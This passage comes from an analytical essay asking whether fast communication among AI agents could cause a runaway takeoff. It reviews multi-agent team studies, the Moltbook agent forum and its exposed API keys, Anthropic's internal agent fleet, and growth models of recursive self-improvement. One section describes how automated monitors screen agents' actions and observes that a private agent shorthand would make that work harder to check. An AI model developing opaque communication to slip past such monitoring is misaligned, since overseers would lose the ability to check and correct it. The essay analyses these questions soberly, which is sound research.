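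Mistakes also spread through teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams but only 4.4 times in teams with a lead, who could check the members' work before using it. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Going by the success rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and teams with a lead failed about as often as a single agent.

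The agents also sometimes misunderstood each other, even though they all wrote English and usually came from the same model family. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same job, made up 1.8 percent in teams with a lead, 3.2 percent in debating teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules. So premise 3, that receivers decode messages as the sender meant them, mostly holds here but gets harder to satisfy as teams become more elaborately organised.

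### Would better models gain more from teamwork?

The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all about a year old or older. Newer models may be better at coordinating. But Kim and colleagues also argue that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because there is less to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. If so, teams would help less on any given task as models improve, though better models could take on harder tasks where teams help again.

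I wouldn't put much weight on the exact threshold. Debating teams did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents scored 62.9 percent. Teams with a lead did much worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored well below 45 percent. The statistical term for the threshold is also only suggestive after Kim and colleagues correct for testing many terms.

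One of their results bears directly on premise 5. Success rose roughly in proportion to a model's score on a general index of capability, and they found no sign that it rose faster at the top of the range. An accelerating effect might still appear in stronger models.

### More tokens or more talk?

Anthropic reports a much bigger benefit from teamwork in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). In its system, a lead agent splits a research question into parts, starts several other agents to search for answers, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 models as the searchers, the team did 90.2 percent better than a single Opus 4 on the company's own test. When both were asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a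 time, and failed.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Anthropic didn't hold the amount of thinking equal between teams and single agents. Its single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens, but adds that switching to a better model raised performance more than doubling the old model's token budget did.

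The team's members also hardly communicate. Searchers report to the lead and can't coordinate with one another, and the lead can't redirect them while they work. Anthropic considers this separation useful because agents that explore on their own are less likely to all follow the same path. Derex and Boyd's students benefited from separation for much the same reason. In early versions of the system, agents distracted each other with too many updates.

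Running three to five search agents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut the time for complicated questions by up to 90 percent. Very little of that saving can have come from faster messages.

A smaller result in the same account looks more like premise 5. Anthropic had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's instructions. Later agents using the new instructions finished their tasks in 40 percent less time because they avoided most of the mistakes. This is a case of what Genewein and colleagues call memetic self-improvement, since one agent's writing made others faster without retraining. But better instructions can only remove the mistakes caused by the old ones, so the saving can't be repeated many times for the same tool. The saving also came from careful testing, and it would have been nearly as large if the new instructions had taken a day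 to reach the agents.

### Why do teams fail?

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, from seven popular software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes these in three groups: poor design, such as unclear roles; agents misunderstanding each other or pursuing conflicting goals; and inadequate checking of results.

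Faster messages would fix few of these problems. They might help when agents act on different versions of the situation, but they would not clarify an agent's role if it was unclear to begin with.

Better models may not be enough either. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if their structure is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises what seems to be a smaller version of their study, with five frameworks and 150 tasks. The researchers tried clearer roles and better ways of directing the team, but these alone didn't solve the problem.

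Those systems used models that are now old, but more recent evidence still doesn't show that teams generally outperform single agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study by Xu and others in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team, at a much lower cost. It also cites work on debates between agents, in which pressure to agree could silence a minority that had the right answer. Fast exchange would presumably make this worse, because the group would agree before the minority had time to find better evidence.

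On the other hand, many of these failures may be fixable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how messages between agents go wrong and reports that its broad categories settled fairly quickly as it added examples. If common failures are limited in number, monitoring software could learn to catch them early, which is one of the uses the paper proposes. However, the paper draws on a limited set of models and tasks, and agents doing more open-ended work may fail in new ways.

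### Every message needs a reader

Brooks's law applies to agents as well as people. Ten agents that all talk to one another form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. A fast network can easily carry messages between that many pairs, but each agent still has to read the messages it gets from the other 999.

If each of 1,000 agents sends all the others one update of 200 tokens, every agent receives 999 × 200 = 199,800 tokens. At 17 bits per token, these take 3.4 milliseconds to arrive over a gigabit line. At an assumed, seemingly generous reading speed of 10,000 tokens per second, an agent needs 20 seconds to read them, almost 6,000 times as long as they took to arrive. Anthropic's lead agent could hold about 200,000 tokens in 2025, so a single round of updates would have filled its context window and left no room for the task.

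Kim and colleagues measured how the work grows in much smaller teams. The number of turns was roughly

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

for *n* agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. For ten agents the formula gives about 157 turns, against 7 for an agent working alone. On a fixed budget, they conclude, each agent has too little capacity left for its own reasoning once there are more than three or four. The formula comes from averages over a few kinds of team, and their largest test had only nine agents, so it would be rash to apply it to thousands. In that test, the weaker of two Gemini models did best in teams of seven, while the stronger one gained little from more than five agents.

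A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found a similar limit for agents that build software applications together. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again because coordination used more tokens than the larger team saved. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so a larger team might still be worth the extra tokens.

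The obvious remedy is a hierarchy. Each group of ten agents reports to a lead, and each group of ten leads reports to a higher lead, up to a single lead at the top. For 1,000 agents, this takes 111 leads and only 1,110 links, and no lead has to read more than ten reports at a time. But each lead has to condense ten reports into one, so the top lead reads 2,000 tokens that summarize the 200,000 the workers wrote.

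Large groups of machines have a reason to compress what they tell each other, even on a perfect network, because reading takes time and memory is limited. This is probably the best support for premise 2 that agent teams offer. Kim and colleagues treat this compression as an unavoidable drawback of working in teams, since some information always gets lost. Anthropic is more positive and writes that "the essence of search is compression".

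However, a summary isn't yet a new concept, because a lead agent normally writes it for one task and nobody uses it again. The pressure to compress also doesn't depend on fast messages, as in the earlier defence of premise 2. It would probably weaken as models got better at reading long texts.

### Two million agents and a message board

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment with a very large population. It works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in forums called "submolts" while people watch. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), some observers saw it as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. If fast exchange among huge numbers of agents were enough to start runaway growth, some sign of it should have appeared on Moltbook.

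*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site had more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is only about five posts and comments per registered agent, so most agents can't have written much. Attention was also extremely uneven. A study by Wang and others, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that a tenth of the posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. A population in which nearly everyone looks at the same few posts resembles the fully connected groups of copiers that did badly in the experiments on human networks.

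Conventions did appear in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them, even across community boundaries. This fits the experiments in which small groups of language models agreed on a name with nobody in charge. But models trained on millions of human forum posts have already learned how forum members behave and how they treat newcomers who behave differently, so some of the same norms would probably have appeared even if the agents had communicated very little.

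There is much less evidence of a new vocabulary. Agents often wrote "my human" to mean the person who runs them, but this shared phrase is ordinary English that a newcomer can understand at once. None of these findings shows agents coining terms and then using them to define further terms, which is the kind of growth that matters for a takeoff.

Cumulative skill would be even more important. It would mean that what agents read on Moltbook let them do things in late February that they couldn't do in January. This is plausible, since many of the agents also work as coding agents or personal assistants. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compares them to programmers who swap advice on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. But upvotes measure popularity, and a popular post doesn't necessarily make its readers better at their jobs. Reading a post doesn't change a model's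 weights, so an agent keeps what it has learned only if it saves a note or finds the post again. To show cumulative skill, someone would have to give the same tasks to agents that used Moltbook and to similar agents that didn't.

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from people, since a person who runs an agent can tell it what to post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that agents "may operate autonomously", and adds that the site's novelty raises questions about what its data show.

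People may have had an even easier way to post as agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys, the codes that agents use to identify themselves to the site. Wiz called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Anyone with an agent's key could presumably have posted in its name. An impressive post on Moltbook might therefore be an agent's own idea, an instruction from its owner or a stranger's joke. Without knowing the proportions, we can't use the site as strong evidence for or against the takeoff argument. It does show that putting huge numbers of agents in contact isn't enough to produce an obvious runaway within a few weeks.

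### Thirty thousand agents at work

Agents with real tasks should be a better test than agents on a forum. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in one evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a researcher who thought the agents had developed "their own dialect". New terms in such a dialect would support premise 2, but they would support premise 4 only if agents that used them solved more problems than agents that used only ordinary English.

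The largest working population with published figures is at Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If they could all talk to one another, they would form about 450 million pairs. The published figures cover agents and their decisions, but not messages between agents. Many of the agents probably worked on separate jobs for different people, which would make them more like 30,000 separate assistants than one team.

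People still direct most of this work. Anthropic rates Claude as "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90 percent of the work is at that level or the one below, where Claude does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Claude does not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

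People read only a small part of what the agents do. Software checks every action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions out of more than a billion, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automatic checks and passes only about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If the agents began to use a private shorthand, their work would be harder for both systems to check, so the company would have a reason to discourage it even if it saved time.

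An outside review found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't show that communication between agents caused the speedup, since the models also improved a great deal over that year.

Message delay can't have slowed these agents much. A billion decisions in a month, spread over 30,000 agents running around the clock, is about one decision per agent every 80 seconds. A network delay of half a millisecond per decision would take up less than a thousandth of one percent of the agent's time. The safety check before each action usually takes seconds, so removing it would save thousands of times more time than removing the network delay.

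## How takeoff models account for communication

None of the groups of machines described so far has grown explosively, but a group still could if each gain helped produce the next. Researchers have tried to work out when that would happen, first in debates between bloggers and later with equations. Most of their models leave out messages, but one early dispute was largely about whether AIs could share what they learned.

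### Many AIs or one?

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the kind of takeoff he thinks the economist Robin Hanson considers most likely. In this scenario, many specialised AIs, none more competent overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills. The group improves itself as a whole and grows exponentially, doubling much faster than today's economy. Yudkowsky warns that he may have misunderstood Hanson, but Hanson later defended the idea that AIs would share.

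This is the closest the debate came to describing a takeoff driven by communication, since no member of the group could achieve it alone. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't happen, mainly because he doubted this report's premise 3. Suppose two AIs run the same program and each sees an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so the two are in effect thinking in different languages. If they looked at one apple together, they could match up their concepts and begin a common language, much as players do in a Lewis game. This would be far harder for AIs with different designs.

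He also expected improvements to stay in the system that made them. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code, so one system would probably pull ahead of the rest. He pointed out that AI programs in 2008 sometimes imported data but hardly ever imported anything another program had learned. Cheaper computing would make this kind of sharing even rarer, because each program would have enough computing power to relearn everything from the raw data.

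In his reply *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on standards, and that those who stick with odd standards usually get left behind. He also thought an AI would need a huge amount of content as well as a good design, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share what they have.

They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members. Hanson compared them to the places that industrialised first. Edinburgh gained an advantage from the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world, because it needed a larger economy around it and other places could copy what it did.

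Hanson and Yudkowsky have both turned out to be partly right. Models from rival companies can exchange English text, and many have similar designs, as Hanson expected. But they can't average their weights, and they usually need trained translators to use one another's internal states, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs built on the same code and deliberately designed to trade what they learned. Something similar is now common, since one company can run tens of thousands of copies of a model.

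Hanson's trading population and Yudkowsky's single system could turn out to be the same thing. If the copies that share most easily all belong to one company, better sharing would help that company pull ahead instead of spreading the gains across the economy, as Hanson hoped it would.

Neither of them treated message delay as important. They disagreed about whether the receiver could use what arrived.

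### Speed isn't enough for a chain reaction

Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reaction, which is a useful comparison for thinking about delay. Each fission causes an average of *k* new fissions. He notes that when *k* is 1.0006, the number of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second. That doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasts less than a tenth of a millisecond.

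If *k* were 0.9994, the generations would be just as short, but the reaction would halve every tenth of a second. Shorter generations speed up growth when *k* is above 1 and speed up decline when it is below 1.

Communication delay is part of the time each generation of improvement takes. Near-instant messages can therefore speed up runaway growth, but they can't start it unless they also increase how much further improvement each improvement brings.

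### The growth equation

Economists express the same distinction in an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. With a constant *c* added for the speed of the work, it says that software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. *R* is the number of researchers working at once.

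The parallel-work exponent, λ, measures how well researchers work side by side. A thousand researchers get 63 times as much done as one if λ is 0.6, and about 500 times as much if it is 0.9.

The last number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.75 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate of *A* falls by about 40 percent each time *A* doubles.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

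*c* · *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. The research-return parameter *r* is λ/β, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

Here are three cases with invented numbers. In all of them β is 0.75:

| Case | λ | *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
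| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100 days | 111 days | 152 days | 255 days |
| Work goes 25% faster | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80 days | 89 days | 121 days | 204 days |
| Better coordination | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 days | 90 days | 66 days | 39 days |

The second case is what happens when a team that spent a fifth of its time waiting for messages no longer has to wait. Less delay raises *c*, so every doubling takes 20 percent less time, but each one still takes longer than the one before. In the third case, better coordination turns a slowdown into an acceleration. (It would probably shorten the first doubling too, but the table keeps that at 100 days to make the change of direction easier to see.)

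### How could communication make growth accelerate?

Communication might raise λ by stopping researchers from repeating one another's work, or by letting them build on new results sooner. It could also lower λ, because agents spend time reading messages and a well-connected group may all follow the same path, as the students in Derex and Boyd's experiment did.

Better coordination can raise λ to at most 1, the value at which a thousand researchers get a thousand times as much done as one because they never duplicate or obstruct each other's work. With β at 0.75, a λ of 1 gives an *r* of 1.33, which is enough for acceleration. If β were 1.5, even perfect coordination would give an *r* of only 0.67, which is not enough.

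A runaway would then require λ to be above 1.5, so that doubling the number of researchers would nearly triple their output. Any λ above 1 means that newcomers make their colleagues more productive as well as doing their own share. This can happen in a small group, such as when two people each have half of an idea. The strongest version of the takeoff argument would require evidence that it continues as a group grows from a thousand to a million.

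The argument could also work in another way, because it includes the claim that new concepts keep making research faster. In the equation, *c* would then rise with *A*. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, growth slows by about 10 percent with each doubling of *A*, so new concepts would have to make research more than 11 percent faster per doubling for growth to accelerate.

This sets a threshold for premise 5, although the threshold depends on the invented values of λ and β. The agent at Anthropic that rewrote a tool's instructions saved later agents 40 percent of their time, which is easily enough for one doubling. But the takeoff argument requires a similar gain across most research tasks, and another at the next doubling. None of the experiments described so far has measured whether gains are that broad or can be repeated.

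Shorter delays can't provide such a series of gains, because by Amdahl's law each halving of the delay helps less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same pattern when AI improves only one of two necessary processes. They call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to speed up the other process.

### How large is *r*?

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) collects estimates of these returns. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips:

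| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

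Forethought estimates that acceleration is about 75 percent likely if the first two loops work together and about 90 percent likely with all three, but the loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

For software, it cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate that *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow sharply at the bottom of that range and accelerate very quickly at the top. If λ were 0.6, an *r* of 0.4 would mean a β of 1.5, the case in which perfect coordination isn't enough. An *r* of 1.2 would mean a β of 0.5, and progress would accelerate without any improvement in communication.

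Forethought's analysis includes communication only implicitly, as part of *r*, because the evidence for *r* comes from the past work of human researchers, who coordinated through meetings, email and published papers. The estimate therefore already includes whatever they lost through duplicated work or misunderstandings. For machines, *r* would be higher or lower than this estimate depending on whether they coordinated better or worse than people.

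Even an *r* above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a hard takeoff. Growth by a factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings. With the invented numbers in the third case above, these would take almost 1,000 days in total, although the last would take less than two days.

Forethought also puts the theoretical limit on the speed of progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) doubling every day or so. It estimates that the software loop has room for about four jumps in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump would need about ten doublings, or roughly ten days at top speed. A takeoff lasting a few days would therefore cover less than one jump, and one lasting a few hours would cover almost nothing. These estimates are very rough, but they are a serious problem for the strict version of hard takeoff, whatever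 drives it.

Sharing concepts could create a feedback loop with a much shorter delay than a training run. One AI writes down a useful concept, others read it and work better, and one of them writes down the next, all perhaps within minutes. Forethought's broad definition of software would presumably include this loop, and Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays. But the loop's *r* is unknown, and if it is below 1, a shorter delay would only make the useful gains run out sooner.

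### Are experiments the bottleneck?

The growth equation assumes AIs can do research just by thinking, but they also have to test their ideas on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a day and its AIs produce 100 ideas a day worth testing. If better communication let the AIs produce 1,000 such ideas a day, 900 would have to wait. The extra thinking would help only if the AIs used it to pick the best 100 ideas or to design experiments that need less computing power.

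Economists disagree about how tight this limit is because they don't know how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out in 2025 by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that companies should randomly assign teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they could progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

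The size of training runs may be another limit. Gundlach and others found in 2025 that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large training runs and 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to use it, so AIs with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop improving. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms.

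This dispute leaves out communication, although sharing results would save chip time by keeping two agents from running the same experiment. The sharing would have to be reliable but hardly needs to be fast. If an experiment takes three hours, a result that arrives a second late will still prevent nearly every repeat.

### Better guesses still need tests

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a model built around the time that tests take. A simulated agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. Many hypotheses lead nowhere, and some depend on earlier discoveries. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing what to test next, but each test takes just as long.

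Let *s* be the chance that the agent knowingly picks the best available hypothesis, and *p* the share of hypotheses that would help. The rest of the time, the agent picks at random. Its chance of choosing a useful hypothesis is therefore

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*

This is how a very intelligent agent (*s* = 0.9) compares with an ordinary one (*s* = 0.1):

| Share of hypotheses that would help | Intelligent agent succeeds | Ordinary agent succeeds | Advantage |
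|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |

The advantage can't exceed nine times (0.9/0.1), however rare useful hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations of six situations, it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When each test took 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

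Luuk calls this a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are useless, and even then it doesn't shorten the necessary tests. He accepts that purely digital work can be an exception, because a computer can run many quick tests at once.

The ceiling of nine comes partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. Since *s* is a probability, an agent can be at most ten times as good at choosing as one with an *s* of 0.1. That starting value is an assumption. If the ordinary agent had an *s* of 0.001, the ceiling would be close to a thousand.

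This model also leaves out communication, since each simulation has only one agent. Luuk says it also omits how people combine earlier results into new ones, which layers of concepts are supposed to help with. If a new concept only helped an agent choose its next test, its benefit would stay under the ceiling. The gain would be small for agents that already choose well, since raising *s* from 0.9 to 1 made the simulated agent only 2 to 12 percent faster.

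But a good concept can also make tests unnecessary. Someone who knows what a metal is can test a few samples for electrical conductivity and make a good guess about hundreds of others. If machines kept finding concepts like that, they could progress much faster than Luuk's agent without speeding up any single test.

Message delay would matter most in the digital exception. If a test takes a millisecond, an agent could run 200 more before a result arrived from the other side of the world. Many of those tests might repeat work that another agent had already done.

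Messages to people could cause much longer delays. In one of Luuk's digital simulations, the intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when 10 of the 100 possible improvements required slow authorisation. Authorisation slowed the intelligent agent proportionally more because it wasted so little time on anything else. So even if machines could communicate instantly, they might spend most of their time waiting for people to authorise improvements.

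### Is AI progress already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI companies are to an acceleration that could continue without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, which is *r*;
2. how strongly research effort responds to better AI;
3. how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient software.

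Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. In the simpler equation for AIs on a fixed stock of chips, the second and third numbers were assumed to multiply to exactly 1, so only *r* mattered.

The first number is estimated at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

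Their best guess is that each additional point has recently raised engineers' productivity by at most about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on the speed of engineering work was unclear. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

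Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from what engineers said about their own work. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the figure doesn't quite match the 16 points. Research speeds up by less than the engineers' tasks do, because it also needs computing power.

The loop may be getting stronger, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

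The conclusion also depends heavily on the estimate that software efficiency triples every year, which dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Ho that it grows tenfold a year when all stages are included. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent, below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. By the same method, AI progress would then already be self-reinforcing. But research effort has probably grown faster too, given how much more computing OpenAI's coding models now use, and that would bring *r* back down.

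Another of their formulas makes acceleration look further away. In it, the second number equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by between 0.15 and 0.3. At least half of all research spending would have to go on running AIs to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish that share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

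As in Forethought's analysis, communication isn't measured separately. If Claude's copies now coordinate better than they did in 2025, the 9 percent includes that benefit along with those of better reasoning and coding. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on people, experiments and running AIs, and how many technical advances come from AI. Those figures would make it much easier to tell whether progress is accelerating, but not how much of it came from machines communicating with each other.
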